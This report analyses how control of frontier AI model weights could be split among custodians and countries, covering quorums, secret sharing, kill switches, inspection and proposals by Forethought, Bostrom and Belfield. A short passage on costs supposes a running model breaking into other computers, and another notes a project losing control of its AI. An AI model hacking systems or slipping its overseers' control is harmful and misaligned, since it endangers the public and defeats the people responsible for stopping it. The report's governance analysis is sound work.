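# Splitting Control of Frontier AI Across Independent Parties and Jurisdictions

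## What can be split, and what it means to control a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They come from a small number of firms in the United States and China, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Splitting control of such a model means that no company, official or country can train, copy, run or release it alone. Several independent parties have to agree first, much as a company may require two signatures on a large cheque. Some proposals divide the finished model into pieces, some divide the right to approve a training run, and others spread the chips and data centres over several countries. Parts of such schemes exist today, but no frontier developer has publicly put a complete one into operation.

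The part of a model most worth protecting is its weights, which are stored as a file of numbers. Frontier models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model perform better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes weights as the parameters that let a model turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the training data or help from the people who built it.

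### From chips to release

To build a frontier model, a developer first needs specialised chips. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A chip supplier can refuse an order, and its government can forbid the sale, as the United States has done with advanced chips bound for China since October 2022. After delivery, the supplier has little control over the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware and found no working prototype of a chip that meters its own use for a regulator. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment four more years.

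Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer that rents from one of these firms depends on a supplier that can cut off its access. Google DeepMind presumably runs mostly on chips that its parent company owns, so it has less need of an outside supplier. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to own computing power too, which would reduce their dependence on outside suppliers.

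The host state is the country where a data centre, a key or a key-holder is located. Few countries matter much as host states. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

Once the machines are in place, a developer can decide alone to start a training run. A cloud provider could switch off rented machines midway and a government could order a halt, but neither is routinely involved in the decision. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. After the run, the developer's staff train the model further and connect it to other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content.

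The developer then stores the finished weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, acknowledges that many employees end up with access to them, because collecting the data and carrying out both rounds of training takes many teams. A company that looks like one party from outside may therefore contain dozens of people who could each take a copy. The paper's first remedy is to give access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it.

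Serving customers requires more copies of a model. Developers tend to train on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, but the copies that serve customers are spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in memory, gives this contrast as its reason for focusing on serving. The developer may not be able to log in to the machines. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business AWS offers other companies' models, the models run in accounts that their developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The host state can also interrupt running copies. A US export order led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer on 12 June 2026, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

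A developer can release a model by keeping the weights and letting people send requests through a website or programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. While the developer hosts the model, it can watch for abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, points out that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can remove the safety training and pass the result on, and the developer may never learn of it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a June 2026 executive order in the United States set up a process for government review of frontier models before release.

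### Why weights differ from uranium and gold

The comparison between joint control of AI and joint control of nuclear material or a bank vault works quite well for chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens a single AI chip to a single centrifuge enriching uranium, because both turn a scarce, controllable input into something powerful. Nuclear inspectors rely on the physical properties of what they inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts centrifuges, measures isotopic ratios and looks for traces of fissile material. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect at a border, but an inspector can still count them.

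The comparison fails for weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place. Unlike the theft of a gold bar, this would not show up in an inventory. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is only somewhat reassuring because weights could have been copied without anyone noticing.

Models are also easy to copy. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about 37 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit network line. Nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites can delete a published model, and Bengio and colleagues think this puts off many casual users, but determined ones will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. Recovering a stolen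 file doesn't undo the theft, as it would with gold or uranium, because the thief may have kept other copies.

A stolen copy of a model can't run without chips, however. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that if models come to draw most of their ability from heavy computation at the time of use, a thief would spend far more running one at commercial scale than it had cost to train. Controlling access to chips is therefore a second line of defence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar argument that nuclear-style verification of AI treaties may be manageable if it concentrates on hardware. But controlling chips is less effective against thieves with larger budgets, and least effective against a state with its own data centres.

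### Custodians, quorums and blocking groups

A custodian is a party that holds a key, a share of the weights, a site or a vote in a scheme. The quorum is the number of custodians who must agree before an action can happen. It is usually written as k of n, meaning that any k of the n custodians are enough. The blocking group is the smallest group of custodians whose refusal stops the action, and it has n − k + 1 members.

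Suppose that a Californian developer, a British testing institute and a Swiss foundation each hold one key to a model, and that any two keys unlock it. Under this 2-of-3 quorum, the developer cannot release the model alone, but it needs only one partner. Blocking a release takes two parties (3 − 2 + 1), so the institute cannot stop the other two. No party has a veto, although people often assume that joint control gives everyone one. A 3-of-3 quorum would give each party a veto, but one lost key or one director's refusal would then be enough to keep the model locked.

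### Starting, stopping and copying

The same three custodians could sensibly use different quorums for different acts, because control of a model consists of at least three powers: starting something, such as a training run or a public release; stopping it; and taking a copy of the weights. Today these powers are held roughly as follows.

| Acting alone | Start a training run or release | Stop it | Take a copy |
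|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, given the machines | Yes, for copies it hosts | Yes |
| Cloud provider | Only with models of its own | Yes, on machines it owns | Depends on how well encryption shields the weights |
| Chip supplier | No | Only by refusing future orders | No |
| Host state | Only by taking over or compelling a company | Yes, by legal order | By seizure or compulsion |

A scheme can divide one form of control without dividing the others. If three parties must approve every release but the developer's engineers keep the weights on their own servers, the approval requirement holds only as long as the engineers respect it. Similarly, an emergency switch held in ten capitals cannot stop a copy of the model that is already outside the developer's servers.

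Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation published as unfinished work, separates the powers to decrypt a model, stop it, and deploy or release it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Nine founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them, or six, would have to agree to decrypt the model. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Formal decisions to deploy a model or release its weights would need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to veto a release on its own. But if the decryption rule is a plain headcount, six other founders could unlock the weights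 over American objections, even though the plan aims to align the right to decide with the practical ability to act.

A party can use a model without holding a copy of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led project among allies and gives two ways for partner countries to benefit. Their users could send requests to a model that the project hosts, or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. The project can still cut off a partner whose users only send requests, but transferring the weights creates another holder, and the project then depends on that holder's security and good faith.

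Controlling a model takes more than technical means. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, with those people answerable if they fail to. In their account, different parties already hold the abilities to build, check and stop, but no structure connects them. Division alone is therefore not the goal, because a custodian who holds a key but has no information about what they are approving adds very little control.

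### Collusion, coercion and defection

The three invented custodians can also show how a scheme breaks while its locks work perfectly.

Collusion means that enough custodians to meet the quorum cooperate to break the agreed rules. For example, the rules might require safety tests before any release, but the Swiss foundation has invested its endowment in the developer and wants the product out by spring. The foundation and the developer then use their keys to release the model without the tests, despite the institute's objection.

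Coercion means forcing a custodian, by law or threat, to approve, refuse or stay silent. Suppose British officials serve the institute's director with a secret order to approve releasing the weights to a government agency, and forbid her to tell the other custodians why. Her approval would be genuine in every technical respect, even though she was forced to give it.

Defection means that a country leaves the scheme or seizes the parts within its reach. For example, the United States could withdraw from the agreement, send guards to the Californian data centre and keep the machines running. Forethought wants both kill switches and divided weights to guard against the same danger, an American takeover of the data centres once AGI exists.

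### Preventing, delaying and revealing

Arrangements also differ in how they deal with a custodian who breaks the rules. Some prevent the violation. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir introduced in 1979, divides a secret so that too few shares reveal nothing about it, and a custodian acting alone cannot recover it. Preventing theft from a model in use is harder. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights ranked eighth in importance. The paper lists the module as something to design and build.

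Other arrangements only delay the copying of a model. If the data centre in the earlier example could send out no more than ten megabits a second, copying Kimi K3 would take about 26 days instead of 37 minutes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a related limit to keep groups of chips from taking an efficient part in a training run spread over many sites. The chips in a group would have fast links to one another and a slow link to the outside, which could still carry text answers to users. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. A delay is useful only if somebody notices the copying and can intervene before it finishes.

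Inspections, cameras, seals and logs only reveal violations. Most verification does the same. Scher and Thiergart describe it as giving one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, because hardware that no state could ever tamper with is too much to ask. However, detection does not guarantee enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites Iran, where inspectors could identify violations but consequences took decades.

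Warnings are more useful for some acts than for others. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so if an inspector discovers it in the first week, governments have time to halt it. Copying the weights may take less than an hour, and custodians who are alerted afterwards learn only that they have lost control of that copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

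## Deciding whether to split control at all

A government that worries about one company or country controlling frontier AI has several alternatives to joint control. It can run a national project, regulate private developers, encourage foreigners to buy shares in them, rely on competition between them, or send in inspectors who hold no keys. Most of these would be quicker to set up than a multinational scheme, but under all of them somebody can still copy a model without anyone else's consent.

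### The case for joint control

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's plan, wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because that country's leader could set up a dictatorship. He expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single democracy, because the members would fear one another and insist on checks, and because few democratic leaders are would-be dictators, so the median leader is unlikely to be one.

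As an illustration, if each of nine leaders independently had a one-in-ten chance of wanting to rule as a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be about one in 1,100. The real figure would be higher, since the same political mood can spread through several democracies at once. The argument also assumes that the median leader decides. In Forethought's plan, the United States has enough votes to settle most questions alone, so the protection covers only the major decisions that need wider agreement.

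Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes a similar case for a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It argues that the partnership could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology firms, and that it could concentrate frontier training in heavily guarded facilities. Such coalitions are legitimate only in a relative sense. MacAskill concedes that his nine founding countries leave out most of the world's people, which he calls unjust, but he thinks a coalition like this may be the only feasible route to meaningful international control.

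Joint control could also make a pause possible. A company whose rival is a few weeks behind loses its lead if it stops to test a worrying model. Countries that pool their money and chips might get far enough ahead to stop for a few months, which Forethought considers potentially very valuable once AI starts to speed up its own development. MacAskill would have the project get that lead by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and he accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. People who favour joint control because they want slower development should therefore check how a scheme plans to get ahead.

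### One country, or companies under regulation

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes the usual proposal for a national project as an American "Manhattan project for AI", competing with a Chinese one. The great advantage of a national project is its short chain of command. Forethought accepts that an international project would have more bureaucracy, which could make it fall behind competitors or lose control of its AI through incompetence. More participants could also make secrets harder to keep.

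But a secret project can also escape the control of its own country's institutions. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the original Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, didn't learn of it until Roosevelt died. He also points out that a nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live outside the United States.

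Regulation leaves development with companies, but a government can have considerable control over a firm it doesn't own. American officials vet defence contractors' staff, work inside their factories, restrict their exports and can require them to fill government orders first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sketches a regime in which developers at first only notify the government of a large training run. Later they might need its approval both to start the run and to release the model. An approval requirement is already a 2-of-2 quorum, since neither the developer nor the regulator can go ahead alone. However, both parties are in the same country, and the developer keeps the weights.

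Forethought acknowledges that well-regulated private development would spread power more widely than one international project and probably allow more innovation. But the companies would continue to race, and regulators may be too slow, because AI could change a great deal before a new rule is drafted and takes effect. Bostrom suggests placing government representatives inside a company or having it meet regularly with a dedicated task force of officials.

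### Shareholders instead of custodians

Bostrom's own proposal, open global investment, relies on property law instead of a new treaty. One or more AI companies would sell shares to individuals, pension funds and governments around the world, including strategic rivals of the host state. In his example, investors from any one foreign country might own up to 20%, and shares with extra votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. The host government could still block an unsafe product, but it would promise not to nationalise the company.

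Worldwide share ownership is meant to give influential investors a reason to oppose the company's seizure, and to give rival states with a share of the profits somewhat less reason to race. Bostrom thinks governments could start at once, because the industry is already close to this arrangement. He also compares inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and about 0.96 for an American national project, even if every American had an equal stake in it. Share ownership is less unequal by these estimates, but both arrangements are extremely unequal, and people in poor countries would have very little influence.

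A shareholder's vote is also much weaker than a custodian's key. The host state could restrict what the company sells abroad, so Bostrom expects rivals such as China to continue their own projects. He concedes that some countries might see a project run jointly by governments as more legitimate, and might prefer one whose profits the United States doesn't tax.

Bostrom includes an optional form of joint control. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need four messages. Any six countries could then stop the data centres by withholding their messages, because only three senders would be left. This divides the power to stop the data centres, but the company keeps the weights.

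### Rival developers and outside inspectors

Competition between AI companies helps more against concentrated power than against dangerous models. If several companies have comparable models, none can easily dominate the others, and customers usually get faster progress and better prices. But a company cannot stop another firm's training run. If it holds back a product because it seems harmful, another may sell it, and if it pauses to add safeguards, it may fall behind a less careful competitor. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or many would be better.

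Inspection lets outsiders notice a dangerous training run without giving them a copy of anything. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes an international agency that would check whether each country enforces its own rules on frontier AI. He describes one way to audit data centres, in which the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns this without seeing what the chip is computing.

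Countries that failed inspection could not import advanced chips. This would be a serious penalty, because many of the steps in making such chips can be done by only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, export-controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

An inspectorate doesn't require anyone new to hold the weights, and it can't deadlock over a release because nobody needs its approval. For training runs, it may be nearly as good as a joint veto and far easier to negotiate, but it is much less useful against copying. Belfield expects that such institutions could take years or decades to build.

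### What joint control costs

The most obvious drawback of splitting control is delay. Forethought deals with it by letting a simple majority make most decisions. But the United States has that majority, so the project gains speed by leaving one country in charge of everyday matters.

Deadlock is worse in an emergency. If a running model starts breaking into other computers, the custodians may disagree about whether to stop it. The scheme could avoid this deadlock by letting any two custodians stop the model and requiring six to restart it. Emergencies that require unlocking a model are harder to handle. If a cyberattack is spreading through hospitals and only the locked model can find the flaw, the custodians need to unlock it quickly. A low quorum for urgent use would save time but would also let a small group take the model by declaring an emergency, and no quorum removes both risks.

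Joint control also creates more places to guard. Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, could keep its secrets with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection. If Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights proves technically feasible, a thief who broke into one country's store would get only part of them. But each data centre that runs the model may hold a complete working copy.

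Bostrom sees an advantage in spreading data centres and weights over several countries, since a government that seized everything on its own soil would still not have the assets abroad. This works for chips, but it works for weights only if no complete copy remains in the seizing government's country.

The consortium could itself become a monopoly. In Forethought's proposal this is deliberate, because MacAskill thinks most of the benefit comes from combining a monopoly on AGI development with limits on the leading country. Members would have to stop frontier training outside the project, so a researcher or customer who disliked its decisions would have nowhere else to go. The draft treaty has two safeguards. It reserves 10% of the shares for countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, and it is temporary, so members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five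 years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But they would be negotiating that arrangement when the project was at its most powerful. MacAskill lists concentration of power among his main hesitations and calls his support for an international project tentative.

### How much time custody buys

Restricting access to one model doesn't stop others from building a similar one. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days these models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. In his count for 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

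How far open-weight models lag depends on the ability measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cyber skills, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

Suppose custodians lock up a model on 1 January, and it is only as good as the best model released that day. If the lags stay the same, the public could download a model of similar general ability in early April and one with similar cyber skills in July. A two-month safety review would take up about two thirds of the shorter period. A model well ahead of anything on the market would take longer to match, particularly if competitors could not study its answers.

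The lag could also shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, although trends this short often don't last.

Other closed developers are even closer. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, with a Google model close behind. If custodians had locked up only one of the two leading models, the other would have remained available.

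Custody can therefore gain more than a few months only if rivals are also restrained. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations. Countries that complied would get a share of the profits and access to some models, and the others would lose all AI-related trade. The project would have to keep revising the threshold, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing.

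Bostrom doubts there is the political will for a binding ban. He also notes that Intelsat, the satellite consortium MacAskill modelled his plan on, never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing system, Intersputnik.

A short lag also weakens part of the case for joint control. If anyone can download a similar model within three months, the original's owner won't dominate for long. MacAskill's fear of a single controlling country is more persuasive if AI starts improving itself so fast that a three-month lead is decisive. His example is a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year. Without such rapid improvement, or a real restraint on rivals, regulation and inspection are probably a better use of effort than shared custody of one model's weights. A shared power to stop data centres is easier to justify because it doesn't depend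 on keeping the weights scarce.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

None of the three main international initiatives of autumn 2026 provides for joint custody. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, calls for mandatory testing before deployment. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The first signatories, headed by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none were from the United States or China. Convening states is the closest the text comes to a joint decision, and it gives them no vote or key.

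In the same month, President Trump and several top executives reached an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its signatories state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but the power to shut down a model stays with its developer. In the text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise fail-safe mechanisms for stopping the operations "within their control", including training and internal use. They also agree to support independent evaluation where appropriate. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

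The number of signatories varies because the declaration stayed open to new ones. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

Macron gave that count in a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to start work on a framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted it ready within a year, with credible and independent oversight. The elements he listed include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but he did not ask developers to share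 custody of their weights.

The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, went further on one point. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of buying them. The switch would protect Barbados from a model it had bought, but the developer could keep running the model everywhere else.

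## Choosing the parties and setting the quorum

Governments that share custody of a model must decide who holds the keys and how many holders have to agree. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan specifies both the countries and the numbers.

### Nine founders and six keys

Forethought lists nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain, which gives them some power over AI development. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China could buy shares and votes, but only founders would hold parts of the encrypted weights.

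Decrypting the model takes six of the nine founders, so any four can block it. The five Five Eyes countries need only one of the four chip countries to join them. The chip countries can block decryption without other founders only if all four refuse. The United States can neither decrypt the model nor block decryption alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests in a footnote using Shamir's secret sharing to divide the key.

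### What a higher quorum costs

Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of gaining control of each founder's key, independent of the others. There are 84 ways to capture exactly six of the nine keys, each with a probability of 0.1⁶ × 0.9³. Adding the small chances of capturing seven, eight or nine gives the attacker a probability of about 0.00006 of unlocking the model.

Suppose each founder also has a one-in-ten chance of being unavailable, because it has lost its key or its government has fallen, when the others have a good reason to use the model. The probability that four or more are unavailable is about 0.008. The table gives both risks for other quorums.

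| Keys needed, of 9 | Chance that an attacker can unlock | Absences that cause deadlock | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 4 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.000008% | 2 | 23% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 1 | 61% |

Raising the quorum from five keys to six increases the risk of deadlock by nine times as much as it reduces the risk of misuse. For an increase from six to seven, that ratio is 729. On these assumptions, six is the best quorum if misuse would be between 9 and 729 times as harmful as deadlock. Someone who thinks a stolen model could kill millions, while a locked one would only delay some research, should prefer seven or more.

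The 10% figure is a convenient assumption. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) uses it for the security councils of Ethereum rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately and record the results on the Ethereum blockchain. Council members hold keys that they can use to change the network's software. These councils are useful evidence because they use quorums of this size with real assets at stake.

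If every key is required, losing one can block the whole process. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its own election because decryption required key parts from all three trustees, and one had permanently lost theirs. According to Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the association decided to repeat the election with a 2-of-3 quorum.

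An attacker can also cause deadlock on purpose. *Stages update*, from L2BEAT, a research group that rates rollups, describes a possible attack on the Optimism network in which the foundation behind the network submits a false record and bribes four of the 13 council members not to act. Reversing the record takes ten members and only nine remain, so the fraud would succeed. If all 13 had to agree, one bribe would be enough. A high quorum is dangerous when stopping something requires custodians to agree, so stopping a model needs a separate quorum.

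*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) gives a formula for the trade-off. The best choice of τ, the fraction of keys needed to spend the money, satisfies τ² = 1/a − 1/b. Here a measures how fast the owner's chance of collecting enough keys falls as τ rises, and b measures the same for a thief. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 2.5, τ is about 0.77, or seven keys of nine. Guarding the keys better raises b, which justifies a higher quorum because each extra key required hinders the thief more.

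The formula is based on the assumption that being locked out is a total loss, at least as bad as theft. That makes sense for bitcoin, but a stolen copy of model weights could do far more harm than a lockout, so the formula probably gives too low a quorum.

### The effective number of parties

These calculations depend on the custodians being independent. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that an attacker gets all five of the Five Eyes' keys through a single cause, such as a flaw in a shared communications system. The attacker then needs one more key from the other four founders and has a 34% chance of getting it. The overall risk of misuse rises from 0.006% to about 0.7%, roughly a hundredfold.

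Raising the quorum reduces the risk but makes deadlock more likely. The founders would need to require eight of the nine keys to bring the risk back to about 0.007%, and the chance of deadlock would then be 24% if the same cause could also disable all five allies. MacAskill picked the Five Eyes partly because they already share secrets, but those ties also make them more likely to fail together.

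The effective number of parties is the number of custodians that remain independent after accounting for shared owners, suppliers, software and governments. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* counts all the keys that belong to one entity as a single party, then finds the smallest number of entities that could meet the quorum. If the Five Eyes count as one party, MacAskill's nine founders become five, and two of the five can unlock the model.

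*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) protects messages between AI agents by sending each one over several routes and accepting the version that most routes deliver. It shows mathematically that safety depends on the largest group of routes that could fail together. Five routes through one provider give no protection against that provider. If the five are split two, two and one among three providers, most routes still deliver the correct message when any one provider is captured.

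The same reasoning gives two tests for a k-of-n scheme. A shared weakness should affect fewer than k custodians, so that it can't be used to unlock the model, and fewer than n − k + 1, so that it can't be used to block everyone from unlocking it. If six of nine keys are required, no weakness should affect more than three custodians. The Five Eyes countries pass the first test because their five keys are one short of the six required, but they fail the second because four keys are enough to block access.

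To estimate the effective number, a designer can go through the following list and group the custodians that give the same answer.

| Possible link | What to find out about each custodian |
|---|---|
| Owner | Who controls it, or has a large stake in it? |
| Government | Which state could order it, or its staff, to act or stay silent? |
| Cloud | Whose machines hold its key or share? |
| Software | Who wrote the program that displays and approves requests, and who can update it? |
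| Staff | Do its key-holders or contractors also work for another custodian? |
| Funding | Who could close it by withholding money? |

The number of effective parties may differ from row to row. If seven of the nine founders kept their keys in devices from one manufacturer, the scheme would have three effective parties against a flaw in those devices, and that flaw alone could unlock the model. The scheme might still have nine against bribery. The designer should take the row with the fewest effective parties seriously, even when the other five look fine.

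Some links between parties are hard to find. Lun and colleagues warn that two apparently separate providers may resell the same infrastructure, and they leave measuring such connections as an open problem. Identity checks don't help much either. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, written for another Ethereum network, points out that a verified council member may still be acting for someone else.

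### States, companies, courts and international bodies

In MacAskill's plan, only states hold keys. Companies may buy shares but get no votes, which he thinks would make the project more legitimate and acceptable to governments. A state has an advantage as a custodian because no other government can lawfully order it to hand over its key. It can also pay for guards and specialists. But its policy may change at the next election, and a small state may rely on a larger one for its defence.

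The Paris Peace Forum proposes a partnership built around mid-sized economies, none of which could overcome the American lead in computing on its own. Custodians from such a group would probably be more independent of Washington than the Five Eyes are. However, they could place a model under shared control only if they had built it or been given it.

Companies usually act faster than governments and have more people who understand what they are approving. The danger is that the developer ends up with most of the keys. Base, a rollup started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has rules to address this. According to its *Security Council*, such a network needs at least eight participants, a quorum of at least 75%, and enough participants outside the operator to block a decision. With eight participants and a quorum of six, three outsiders are enough. The operator could still hold the other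 five keys, one short of the quorum, like the Five Eyes. Buterin calls this kind of safeguard "still far from perfect".

A court is used to hearing both sides and giving reasons, and its judges are usually harder to dismiss than officials. It would suit decisions that can wait, such as whether a proposed release breaks the agreed rules, but not emergencies. It also applies its own country's law, which that country's legislature can change.

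International bodies can represent countries that hold no key, but their members control them. If the founders controlled the board of a new agency, giving it a tenth key would add little independence. Existing agencies also have limited powers. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that the IAEA can report violations but has no authority to act on them. It passes serious cases to the UN Security Council. The overview describes the result as "gridlock by default", because nine of the Council's 15 members must agree and any of the five permanent members can veto.

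A mixed group of custodians is probably better than nine of the same kind, if its members answer to different governments. If the US government already holds a key, a Swiss foundation adds more independence than an American foundation would.

Custodians need the skill to check what they are approving. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reports that most members of Arbitrum's council run their own checking tools. Council members on the rollup Scroll once found a wrongly set permission before an upgrade went through. Checking slows decisions, and Arbitrum's council takes at least 24 hours on average to act.

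### When votes and keys disagree

MacAskill divides the votes very differently from the keys. The US gets 52% of the shares, the other eight founders split 15%, and later investors can buy 23%. The last 10% is reserved for countries that follow the rules.

The keys do not enforce the American veto over major decisions. Six other founders could decrypt the model without the United States and release it, although doing so would break the treaty.

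The opposite mismatch is also possible. MacAskill's draft treaty omits the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree to a major decision, and requires only two thirds of the votes. Shares owned by companies carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5% (assuming the 10% for countries in good standing does carry votes). It could then approve a release alone, but four founders could block that lawful decision by refusing to supply their keys. If countries bought slightly more than one percentage point of the 23%, the American share would fall below two thirds. Preventing one country from approving a release alone is too important a safeguard to depend on who buys the shares.

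Where the two sets of rules differ, the keyholders decide what happens, at least until someone goes to court or uses military force. Optimism's token-holders, for example, vote on upgrades, but the software doesn't enforce the result. L2BEAT notes that carrying out the vote therefore depends on the council members signing what the voters approved.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has had a similar gap for decades. Selling its gold requires 85% of the votes (IMF 2016). Under the *Rules and Regulations of the International Monetary Fund*, the gold is kept in the United States, Britain, France and India, in depositories that those countries choose. The other members trust the hosts to respect the vote. That trust would be harder to justify for model weights, because a host could copy them unnoticed.

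To match the keys to the American veto, the founders could use two locks, one opened by the United States and the other by any five of the other eight founders. Optimism already uses a similar arrangement for upgrades, which need both its 10-of-13 council and its foundation. The United States still couldn't unlock the model alone, and neither could the others. But at the same one-in-ten rates, the chance of deadlock would rise from 0.8% to about 10%, mainly because the absence of the United States alone could now prevent the model from being unlocked.

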